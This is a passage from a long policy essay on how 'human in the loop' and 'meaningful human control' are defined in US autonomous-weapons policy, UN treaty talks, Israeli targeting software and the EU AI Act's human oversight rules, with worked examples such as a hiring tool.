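At launch, the drones are clearly semi-autonomous because an operator selected a discrete group of tanks. After the tanks scatter, the classification depends largely on whether the drones have kept track of them. A drone that has followed one tank continuously since it left the formation can still attack a tank that the operator selected, even though the group no longer looks like one. If the drones have lost the tanks, they can only search for vehicles that resemble tanks. They would then be searching for a type of target, which the 2023 definition excludes.

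Just Security says it is uncertain whether the swarm should be authorised to search within the area it was sent to. Setting a boundary doesn't solve the problem. At an assumed speed of 30 km/h, a tank can cover 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres before the drones take off. That circle might also contain another unit's tanks, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

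The directive requires a weapon that can't complete its attack within the limits the commander intended to break off or get more input from an operator. A well-designed swarm would send back what it detects and wait. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the swarm would have to leave the tanks alone, and a commander under fire may object to that. If the drones attack anyway and hit an unlawful target, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

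Actual attacks are harder to classify, because outsiders seldom know what the operator selected. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya. Because the drone didn't need a data connection to its operator, some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputed this. A lost connection is weak evidence either way. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, for example, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue by themselves if the signal dropped.

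### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over who sets the limits on military use of the company's model, Claude. One disputed use was in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic wanted to keep two limits in its terms, one against fully autonomous weapons and one against mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become important for defence but thought current models were too unreliable to run them.

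The directive helps explain why the two sides couldn't settle this by pointing to existing policy. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review complies with the directive, so "any lawful purpose" could include one. The Pentagon can also waive the review or rewrite the directive by itself, so a supplier that wants a lasting limit has reason to want it in the contract, which the Pentagon can't change alone. The Pentagon could reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful weapons it may use.

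When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned how the government treated a supplier, and neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs.

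### Doctrine, and an order to rewrite the directive

In the same month, new American targeting doctrine described future AI that would initiate actions while humans monitored it. Targeting is the whole process of choosing what to attack and with what, so it includes much more than firing. A person who monitors actions a machine started is at most on the loop.

The Pentagon has also stated that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true if none of the actions that AI may initiate are critical, or if the Pentagon counts a monitor as someone in the loop. An operator's job would be very different in each case, and the word "critical" doesn't make clear which the Pentagon means.

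On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a period that ended on 3 September. It also requires him to review the directive every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision.

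The memorandum requires the new text to respect the chain of command but doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep the phrase or replace it. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. An operator with a stop button could satisfy that definition, and perhaps so could an analyst who reads the logs the next morning and has an engineer change the software. If the new directive relied on this definition alone, it would require less of people than the old one does.

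Under the memorandum, contracts or other arrangements must also ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The White House text doesn't name Anthropic, but it rules out letting a company switch off its model when the military breaks an agreed limit.

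No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon had meanwhile gone ahead with reorganising. On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is supposed to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day the Army ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous systems, including combat vehicles and artillery, so that it can field them by the 2028 fiscal year. On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the new command.

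Congress was considering something similar. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget. Only the Senate's version had this provision when the National Law Review described it, so it might be dropped in negotiations with the House. The command would also have authority over operational testing, which the directive relies on heavily to show that operators can exercise judgement over a weapon. A command that is trying to field weapons quickly may not be the best judge of whether they have passed those tests.

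### The case against "loop"

Military officials had doubts about the phrase well before these changes. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators that the United States had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act fast enough. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. In an essay the same year, Joseph Chapa, another defence official, asked people to stop using the phrase because, he argued, it hides the importance of human judgement and its connection with the laws of war.

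DiNapoli, who collects these remarks, makes the fullest case for dropping the phrase. He thinks it will get harder to decide which loop someone means as machines take on more varied tasks. The US Air Force, for example, is developing uncrewed aircraft that will fly with a crewed fighter and take general orders from its pilot. If one of them leaves its assigned task to attack a sudden threat to the pilot, the pilot will have ordered the original task but not the attack. Observers could then reasonably disagree about whether the pilot was in the loop, on it or out of it.

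He also objects that the phrase sets no minimum standard for what the person does. The US Army's C-RAM system detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar shells and shoots at them with a rapid-fire gun. An operator certifies the target, usually in a very short time. A former operator of such a system described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, at the limit of human reaction time. The phrase "in the loop" applies equally to someone who presses the button every time a light comes on and someone who has studied the target for an hour.

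The phrase can also draw attention to the wrong people. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, who had lost track of which station was steering the ship. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system made such mistakes more likely. DiNapoli thinks the phrase encourages investigators to look no further than the operator, as one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The phrase can hardly be the main cause, since people blamed ships' crews long before it was in use, but it doesn't draw attention to the designers either.

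His last objection is that the loop puts the machine at the centre and defines the human's place in relation to it, when people ought to be in charge of the whole system. This objection is mostly about emphasis, since an officer in charge of a system may still need to know whether it will wait for an answer before firing.

### Before the weapon

DiNapoli's most practical argument is that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover some of the software used to find targets. At a US Army exercise in 2020, a system called TITAN gathered and processed data from many sources, another called Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and produce coordinates, and a third called FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. None of these is a weapon system, so the directive doesn't apply to them. Nor would it apply to an American equivalent of the Gospel, the software that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend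 targets to human analysts, unless someone built it into a weapon.

A strike planned this way can have a human in the loop at the end, when an officer looks at the recommended target and approves the attack. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target. But if the officer has only the software's list to go on, and the next recommendation is already waiting, the review is close to nominal. The directive regulates the missile but not the software that did most of the selecting. The CSIS paper proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

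DiNapoli proposes a standard that would apply to both the software and the weapon. He calls it "meaningful human control", a term from the treaty talks, and a system meets it if a human retains the ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes. People can do this at different stages, including design and testing. Unlike most other proposed definitions, his doesn't require that someone be able to intervene during the attack. He thinks that requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what countries already do.

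An officer who knows nothing about a target except that it is on a list would fail the test. But the test is a poor guide to what happens after launch. Suppose one drone attacks only if its operator consents, and an otherwise identical drone attacks unless its operator objects. Both could pass, because a commander might understand both and have shaped both by choosing the area and the targets. If the operator's radio fails, the first drone does nothing and the second attacks.

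### The case for keeping it

The best reason to keep the old terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" is that they specify what happens when nobody answers, as long as speakers use them consistently and make clear which decision they mean. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't specify this, and "meaningful human control" doesn't necessarily do so.

Some defence scholars still find the loop useful for analysis. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe how growing autonomy can erode a military decision loop and try to identify where. They want people to keep a defined role in these decisions. DiNapoli himself accepts that the term may work for a single, isolated decision.

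The phrase is also short enough for a public statement. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". His audience knew which weapons he meant and could have challenged him if one had started firing by itself. It would be much harder to show that the Pentagon had broken a promise of appropriate judgement.

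A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because the framework specified the decision, "critical" left less room for argument than it does when applied to operational decisions in general. NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI that the framework accompanied, along with "associated guidance", so this rule has probably lapsed unless another law or order preserves it. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

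## Meaningful human control in treaty talks, from 2013

### What Article 36 asked for

"Meaningful human control", the standard DiNapoli would use instead of "human in the loop", started as a campaigner's phrase. Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined it in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know what the government would count as control.

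Heather Roff, who later worked with Moyes on the idea, describes his answer in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Under it, the people behind an attack must have adequate information about its context and be accountable for it, and an operator must start the attack with a positive action. That action is an authorisation, so a human is in the loop for every attack.

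One attack can include many shots, though, and the operator wouldn't have to approve each one. According to Roff, Moyes focused on individual attacks because he wanted to limit weapons in time and space. Suppose an operator launches a drone on Monday to look for tanks, and on Thursday it destroys one in a town 200 km away. The operator knew nothing about that town on Monday, so launching the drone can hardly count as control over what happened there.

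Roff also reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to get governments talking about a ban. The phrase suited that purpose because few diplomats want to argue against meaningful control, but it didn't specify what "meaningful" required.

Roff and Moyes tried to set out what meaningful human control requires in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats. They started from two claims they expected most people to accept. A machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, with no real awareness of the situation, isn't in control either. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its users, a chance for people to act and intervene in time, and accountability. They also described control at three stages. Before a war, engineers test weapons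 and armies write rules and train people. During the war, commanders and operators decide on attacks, and afterwards someone has to answer for what went wrong.

Roff has since complained that people mistake this for physical control over the weapon, which no army has ever had, since even an archer cannot steer an arrow after releasing it. She finds the idea of a loop unhelpful for the same reason. In another 2016 paper, she argued that the American standard of appropriate human judgement amounts to the same thing as meaningful human control.

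Her broad reading is hard to use as a restriction. If test programmes, training manuals and military courts all contribute to human control, most established armies can claim to have plenty of it. The 2016 paper's most useful claim is the one about the fire button, because a soldier who presses it in ignorance isn't in control, no matter how good the training manual is.

### Tracking and tracing

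The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They applied this theory to people and machines working together and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

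- **Tracking.** The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had called for different behaviour, the system would have behaved differently.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person has to understand what the system can do, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

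A commander might send a radar-hunting loitering munition like the Harpy over an empty stretch of desert for 30 minutes, after checking that the only radars there belong to the enemy's air defences. The munition responds only to radar signals, but within that area and that half-hour a signal is a good guide to what the commander has reason to attack, so the munition tracks those reasons fairly well.

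Now suppose the commander sends the same munition over a city for six hours. In the fourth hour, the enemy switches on a radar beside a hospital. The commander would have called off the attack because of the patients, but the munition cannot detect patients, so it dives at the radar. Tracking has failed, although the machine worked as its makers intended. A shorter flight would have made this less likely, because the facts the commander checked before launch would have had less time to change.

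The tracing condition depends on what the people involved understand. A commander who has trained with the munition and knows that it can't recognise a hospital satisfies the condition both in the desert and over the city. But if a software update adds new kinds of radar to the munition's target list and nobody tells the crew, there may be no single person who understands what the munition might do. The engineers understand the new list but don't know where the munition will be used, and the crew, who do know, are unaware that the list has changed.

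Having an operator approve each dive improves tracking a great deal if the operator has a clear picture of the hospital and enough time to look at it. If the operator sees only a grey smudge for three seconds, the dive still depends almost entirely on the radar signal. A human in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a weapon to meet both conditions.

The account is better for finding faults in a design than for writing a law. Someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant when a pilot, a general and a lawyer want different things, and how often the weapon may err. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven didn't give a threshold, so two governments could apply the same conditions to the same munition and reach different conclusions.

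### What governments want from a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The states that want a binding rule include Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Panama. Austria's delegate warned that without one, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Panama's delegate stressed that human control makes it possible to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. Campaigners worry that the weapons will spread before diplomats finish. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a treaty negotiation limited to one year.

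The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, has the most specific proposals. That law already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes two rules that go beyond existing law.

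The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons wouldn't pose a serious risk of attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be taking children to school again by the time the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to change its use in that way.

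The ICRC's delegate told the final session of talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC doesn't ask for someone to steer the weapon. Its position is close to Roff's reading and answers several of the objections to the phrase.

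The United States has objected to the wording for years. In 2025 its delegation said that the draft's combination of human judgement and control was a new term that the law of armed conflict didn't require, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, an account of the talks by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. The delegation also said that states read such terms differently, and wanted the negotiating group to explain what existing law requires and which practical measures help people comply. Israel's delegate objected that the phrase could suggest continuous supervision, even though people may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to switch it on.

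Singapore objected on practical grounds to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate pointed out that air defences may have only seconds to react, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully and so fails the time condition for a veto. This is a good argument against requiring constant supervision, but the ICRC's proposals don't depend on constant supervision, since operators can set a battery in advance to fire only at incoming missiles.

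Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. At a September 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could help reduce harm in war. Türkiye opposes using the talks as a step towards a treaty. India wants more discussion and doesn't want the technology stigmatised.

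The Americans are right that governments understand the phrase differently, but that seems like a reason to negotiate a definition rather than to treat existing law as enough. Governments can also disagree about what existing law requires of someone who launches a drone and loses contact with it. The two sides are closer on the human's role than their speeches suggest, since few delegations insist that a person control every shot. They are much further apart on whether to ban some weapons that existing law might allow, and on whether any agreement should be legally binding.

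### Moving the word "human"

The group of government experts that handles the talks adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. One was that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Another was that "human-machine interaction", which could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should keep the use of weapons lawful. The principles mentioned control only in a reference to the military chain of command, and a state could accept them all without giving any operator a way to stop a weapon.

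Later drafts went further. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated that December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also had a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In September 2026, the day before the talks were due to end, in den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty and others thought "should" would weaken existing duties.

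The final report refers to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer describes the control, as it did in the draft. Portugal's delegate had insisted that control must be inherently human. The British delegate replied that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that may be needed, and that it is most important for people to make the judgements the law demands. Greece preferred the draft's word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

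Humans may exercise control directly or indirectly, as Italy's delegate noted after the report was adopted without a vote. Indirect control presumably includes choosing a weapon's targets, area and duration before launch. Türkiye said for the record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control. The American delegation, summarizing the result, praised the paragraphs on the human role. The report therefore requires human judgement, but not a human in or on the loop.

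The group adopted the non-binding report by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, but the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th after In den Bosch suggested that they "stop the clock". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the references to human control and judgement but listed several late cuts, which it blamed on states including Russia and the United States. The final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons. The ICRC had wanted to keep the requirement that a weapon be adequately predictable and reliable, which it considered essential to making human control meaningful. Roff and Moyes had asked for the same two qualities in 2016, and a commander who can't predict a weapon will struggle to satisfy the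 tracking condition.

The report does contain a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the group had failed to agree on for a decade. In the Greek version given in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the definition covers one or more weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations' transcript, In den Bosch explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", so what engineers designed it to do doesn't matter. The American directive's exemptions, by contrast, depend partly on how people intend to use a weapon.

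The definition excludes attacks in which people have chosen the specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch, like the American directive, distinguished a particular formation from a category such as tanks, so the definition still applies to a weapon that searches for any tank. This may be awkward in practice, because a person may pick the target on one flight and a machine on the next, even though the drone's capabilities haven't changed.

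### Two more years

The member states had a chance to open treaty negotiations based on the report when they met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the Seventh Review Conference. Seven countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

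The conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 instead. The group will work on an instrument about how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, Anews reports. It could be a binding protocol, but nobody has promised one. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

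Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts, who previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, must now develop the instrument itself, but the states that oppose a treaty can still block one in 2028.

Supporters could take the talks to the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote, so no single country could block them. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the General Assembly can't make the United States or Russia join the resulting treaty, and those are two of the countries whose weapons the supporters most want to restrict.

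### Twenty seconds a target

Even a strict treaty with the September definition would not cover software that recommends a target for a person to approve. The best-known examples come from Israel's war in Gaza, where the Gospel recommends mainly buildings and Lavender marks people.

Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in April 2024, after interviewing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though a sample check had found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

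At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people had a loose connection to militants or none. (The list included people the army never attacked, so neither number is a count of strikes.)

Israel's army disputed the account. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

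The officers' claims are hard to verify because the officers were anonymous and the army has the records. But both accounts could be accurate, since the army's reply mostly describes what analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they did. An order to examine each target independently doesn't ensure that anyone has time to follow it, as shown by the insurance doctors who spent 1.2 seconds a claim.

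If the officers' account is right, a human was in the loop for each of these strikes, but only as a nominal reviewer. The approval was a positive action, and the army could identify the officer who gave it, but that officer lacked the information that Article 36 had asked for in 2013. Tracking was also weak, because the commander had reason to attack militants, and an officer who checked only whether the target was a man would have caught hardly any of the civilian men on the list. Automation bias could weaken the review further, even for officers with more time.

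Governments have some reason to keep such software out of a weapons treaty. Armies use computers throughout their planning, and a definition that included all of them would be much harder to agree on. The duty to verify targets also applies whether a person or a machine suggested them. But that duty sets no minimum review time, and the workload is growing. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025.

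### The nuclear promises

Some governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

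These promises are easier to make because they concern one rare decision by a handful of people, and no nuclear power wants a machine to start a war by mistake. They are also clearer than "meaningful human control" about what happens if nobody acts. A leader authorises the use of the weapons, so there should be no launch without an order. None of the promises is a treaty, and outsiders can't inspect the command systems to check that a government has kept its word.

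The statements also differ in what they cover. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. Their statement would allow software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response that a president approved six minutes later. The 2022 promise also covers actions that inform the decision, so it should apply to some of the people who assess a warning, as Petrov did in 1983.

American commitments have become narrower since then. The United States included the promise about nuclear weapons in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out. NSPM-11 has probably ended the 2024 rule about a human in the loop. A defence law from December 2024 still makes it American policy that AI shouldn't compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That phrase covers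 the step between the president's order and the launch, but not the assessment of the warning that led to the order.

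## Human oversight in the EU AI Act, from 2019

In April 2019, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 2019) brought terms such as "human in the loop" into EU policy on civilian AI. The guidelines, written by 52 experts advising the European Commission, listed human agency and oversight first among seven requirements and described three forms of oversight. They were voluntary, but the Commission drew on them when it wrote the AI Act.

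### In, on and in command

According to the guidelines, having a human in the loop means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The experts thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. Having a human on the loop means "human intervention during the design cycle of the system and monitoring the system's operation". A human in command can oversee everything the system does, including its effects on society, and can decide when and how to use it. This may include not using it in a particular situation, or making sure that someone can override it.

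The first definition is looser than the one in weapons policy, because a person who can intervene in every decision may not have to approve any of them. A clerk who can veto refusals of benefits but never has to sign them is in the loop under the guidelines, but on the loop by Baum and Laux's gate test.

The second definition departs further from military usage, in which a human on the loop watches a weapon while it operates and can step in. By that usage, an engineer who decides years before launch what a missile's seeker will recognise sets limits on the missile but is out of the loop once it flies. Under the guidelines, the engineer's work is part of having a human on the loop. The definition also mentions monitoring, so design work alone may not be enough, but it doesn't require the person monitoring the system to be able to stop it.

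Baum and Laux also count advance choices as being on the loop, but only if they concern a particular use of a system in service and people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. An employer that lowers a hiring tool's cut-off score after looking at a month of results would be on the loop.

"In command" has no close counterpart in the military terms. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy over a desert decides when and how to use it, and so is in command, but is out of the loop for each radar it attacks. Even so, the labels stayed in use after the guidelines, and the Spanish government's open data site, datos.gob.es (2026), was still using all three in May 2026.

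### What Article 14 requires

The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave examples of oversight instead of labels. An official might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect. A bank might let software reject credit card applications if a person could review the rejections later. A driverless car might have a stop button, and its designers might program it to stop driving when its sensors became unreliable. These examples cover four of the six powers: authorising, reviewing afterwards, stopping and setting limits.

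The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, doesn't prescribe any one of them. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The main rules, in Articles 14 and 26, set out what people must be able to do, without using the words "in the loop" or "on the loop".

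Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. *Better together*, an academic article on oversight and fairness, points out that the 2019 guidelines also connected oversight with human autonomy, which the Act doesn't state as an aim. The difference matters if a reviewer adds more errors than they remove. Such a reviewer does little to reduce risk, but someone who values autonomy might still want a person to decide.

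The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the context, and how far the system acts by itself.

The provider must then supply the system in a form that gives its overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

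| What the overseer must be able to do | Closest power |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant strengths and limits, and watch for faults | Stop |
| Stay aware that people may rely on its output too much | Override |
| Interpret the output correctly | Override |
| Choose not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output | Override |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar | Stop |

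The first three describe what a person needs to use the other two well, and aren't powers in themselves. The fourth covers more than overriding, because someone who decides not to use the system for certain cases is setting limits, and someone who reverses an output that has already taken effect is reviewing it afterwards.

The list doesn't include authorising or vetoing. A provider may include an approval step, and for some systems it may be the only sensible way to protect people, but none of the five abilities requires one. A system that acts immediately might comply if a person can reverse the result the next day, provided that the harm is reversible. The article also sets no minimum time for noticing a problem and acting on it. Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 14, as they do the GDPR's Article 22, for not accounting for how differently people can be involved.

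The Commission's 2021 draft would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final text requires them to "properly understand" only the relevant ones. This standard is more realistic, since even the engineers who build a large neural network don't fully understand it, but it is also more open to dispute during an inspection.

### Two people for a face match

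Article 14 does require a human in the loop for one use, remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a list. (Unlocking a phone with your own face doesn't count.) The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so these people authorise the action.

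Suppose a stadium uses software to check arriving fans' faces against a list of people it has banned, and the software produces 100 false matches in a season. If a trained checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, one checker would turn away 10 innocent fans. Adding a second checker who made independent mistakes would reduce that to 1. But if the second checker saw the first one's answer and always agreed, the number would stay at 10. Two careful people can also make the same mistake over a blurred photograph, so the true figure would probably be between 1 and 10.

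The word "separately" is therefore the most important part of the rule. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. A log records who clicked and when, but may not show whether the second person looked at the photograph. Uber's use of two reviewers for each closed account failed to convince the Amsterdam court for much the same reason.

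The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This could exempt many of the systems whose mistakes would be most serious, although other limits remain. Under Article 26, police who use a biometric identification system on recorded material to search for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They also can't base a decision with adverse legal effects "solely" on the match, a word that has the same weakness here as in data protection law.

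### The deployer's part

Article 26 also requires deployers of any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These are close to the criteria that European data protection authorities use to decide whether human involvement is meaningful. Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations setting up oversight look to the GDPR for guidance. (IAPP is an association for privacy professionals.)

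The list doesn't include time. Time could count as "support", but the article lets deployers organise their own staff, so they decide how many cases each overseer gets.

Overseers can also lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of help. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

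### A hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The chain receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs, and the tool recommends rejecting 1,500 of them. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as this one does.

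As the provider, the software company has to design a screen that lets a recruiter interpret the scores and disregard them. In practice, this means showing the application next to the score and letting the recruiter put a low-scoring applicant through. The recruiter must also be able to halt the tool safely. If it stops halfway through sending rejections, a safe state would presumably leave the remaining applicants pending. The instructions have to explain the oversight measures and the tool's known limits, such as poor accuracy for people with foreign qualifications.

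The provider also has to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone scoring below 50 with one click. It could leave out the "reject all" button, which would be a built-in measure, or tell employers to check a sample of the rejections, which would be a measure for the deployer. The built-in measure is harder to ignore. In general, no outside body checks a hiring tool before it goes on sale, because the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance.

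The supermarket chain is the deployer. It must choose recruiters who are able to oversee the tool, train them and give them authority to disagree with it. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the chain has reason to think the tool is putting applicants' rights at risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using the tool on its own staff, for example to decide on promotions, it must also tell them and their representatives.

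The chain will need evidence of all this. The IAPP article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that firms tend to point to an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart might name the recruiter but wouldn't show what training she had or whether she had ever overruled a score.

The recruiter must know what a score means, so that she doesn't read 62 as a 62% chance of doing well in the job. She must be able to advance a good applicant who has a low score, and to stop the tool if something is wrong. If she has two eight-hour days to review the 1,500 recommended rejections, she can spend about 38 seconds on each. Five minutes each would take 125 hours, more than three working weeks. Article 26 doesn't specify which of these the chain must allow time for.

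The chain might ask her to review only the 300 applicants nearest the cut-off, which would take 25 hours. It would then reject the other 1,200 without human review, and would need an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR to do so. The AI Act permits either arrangement in principle.

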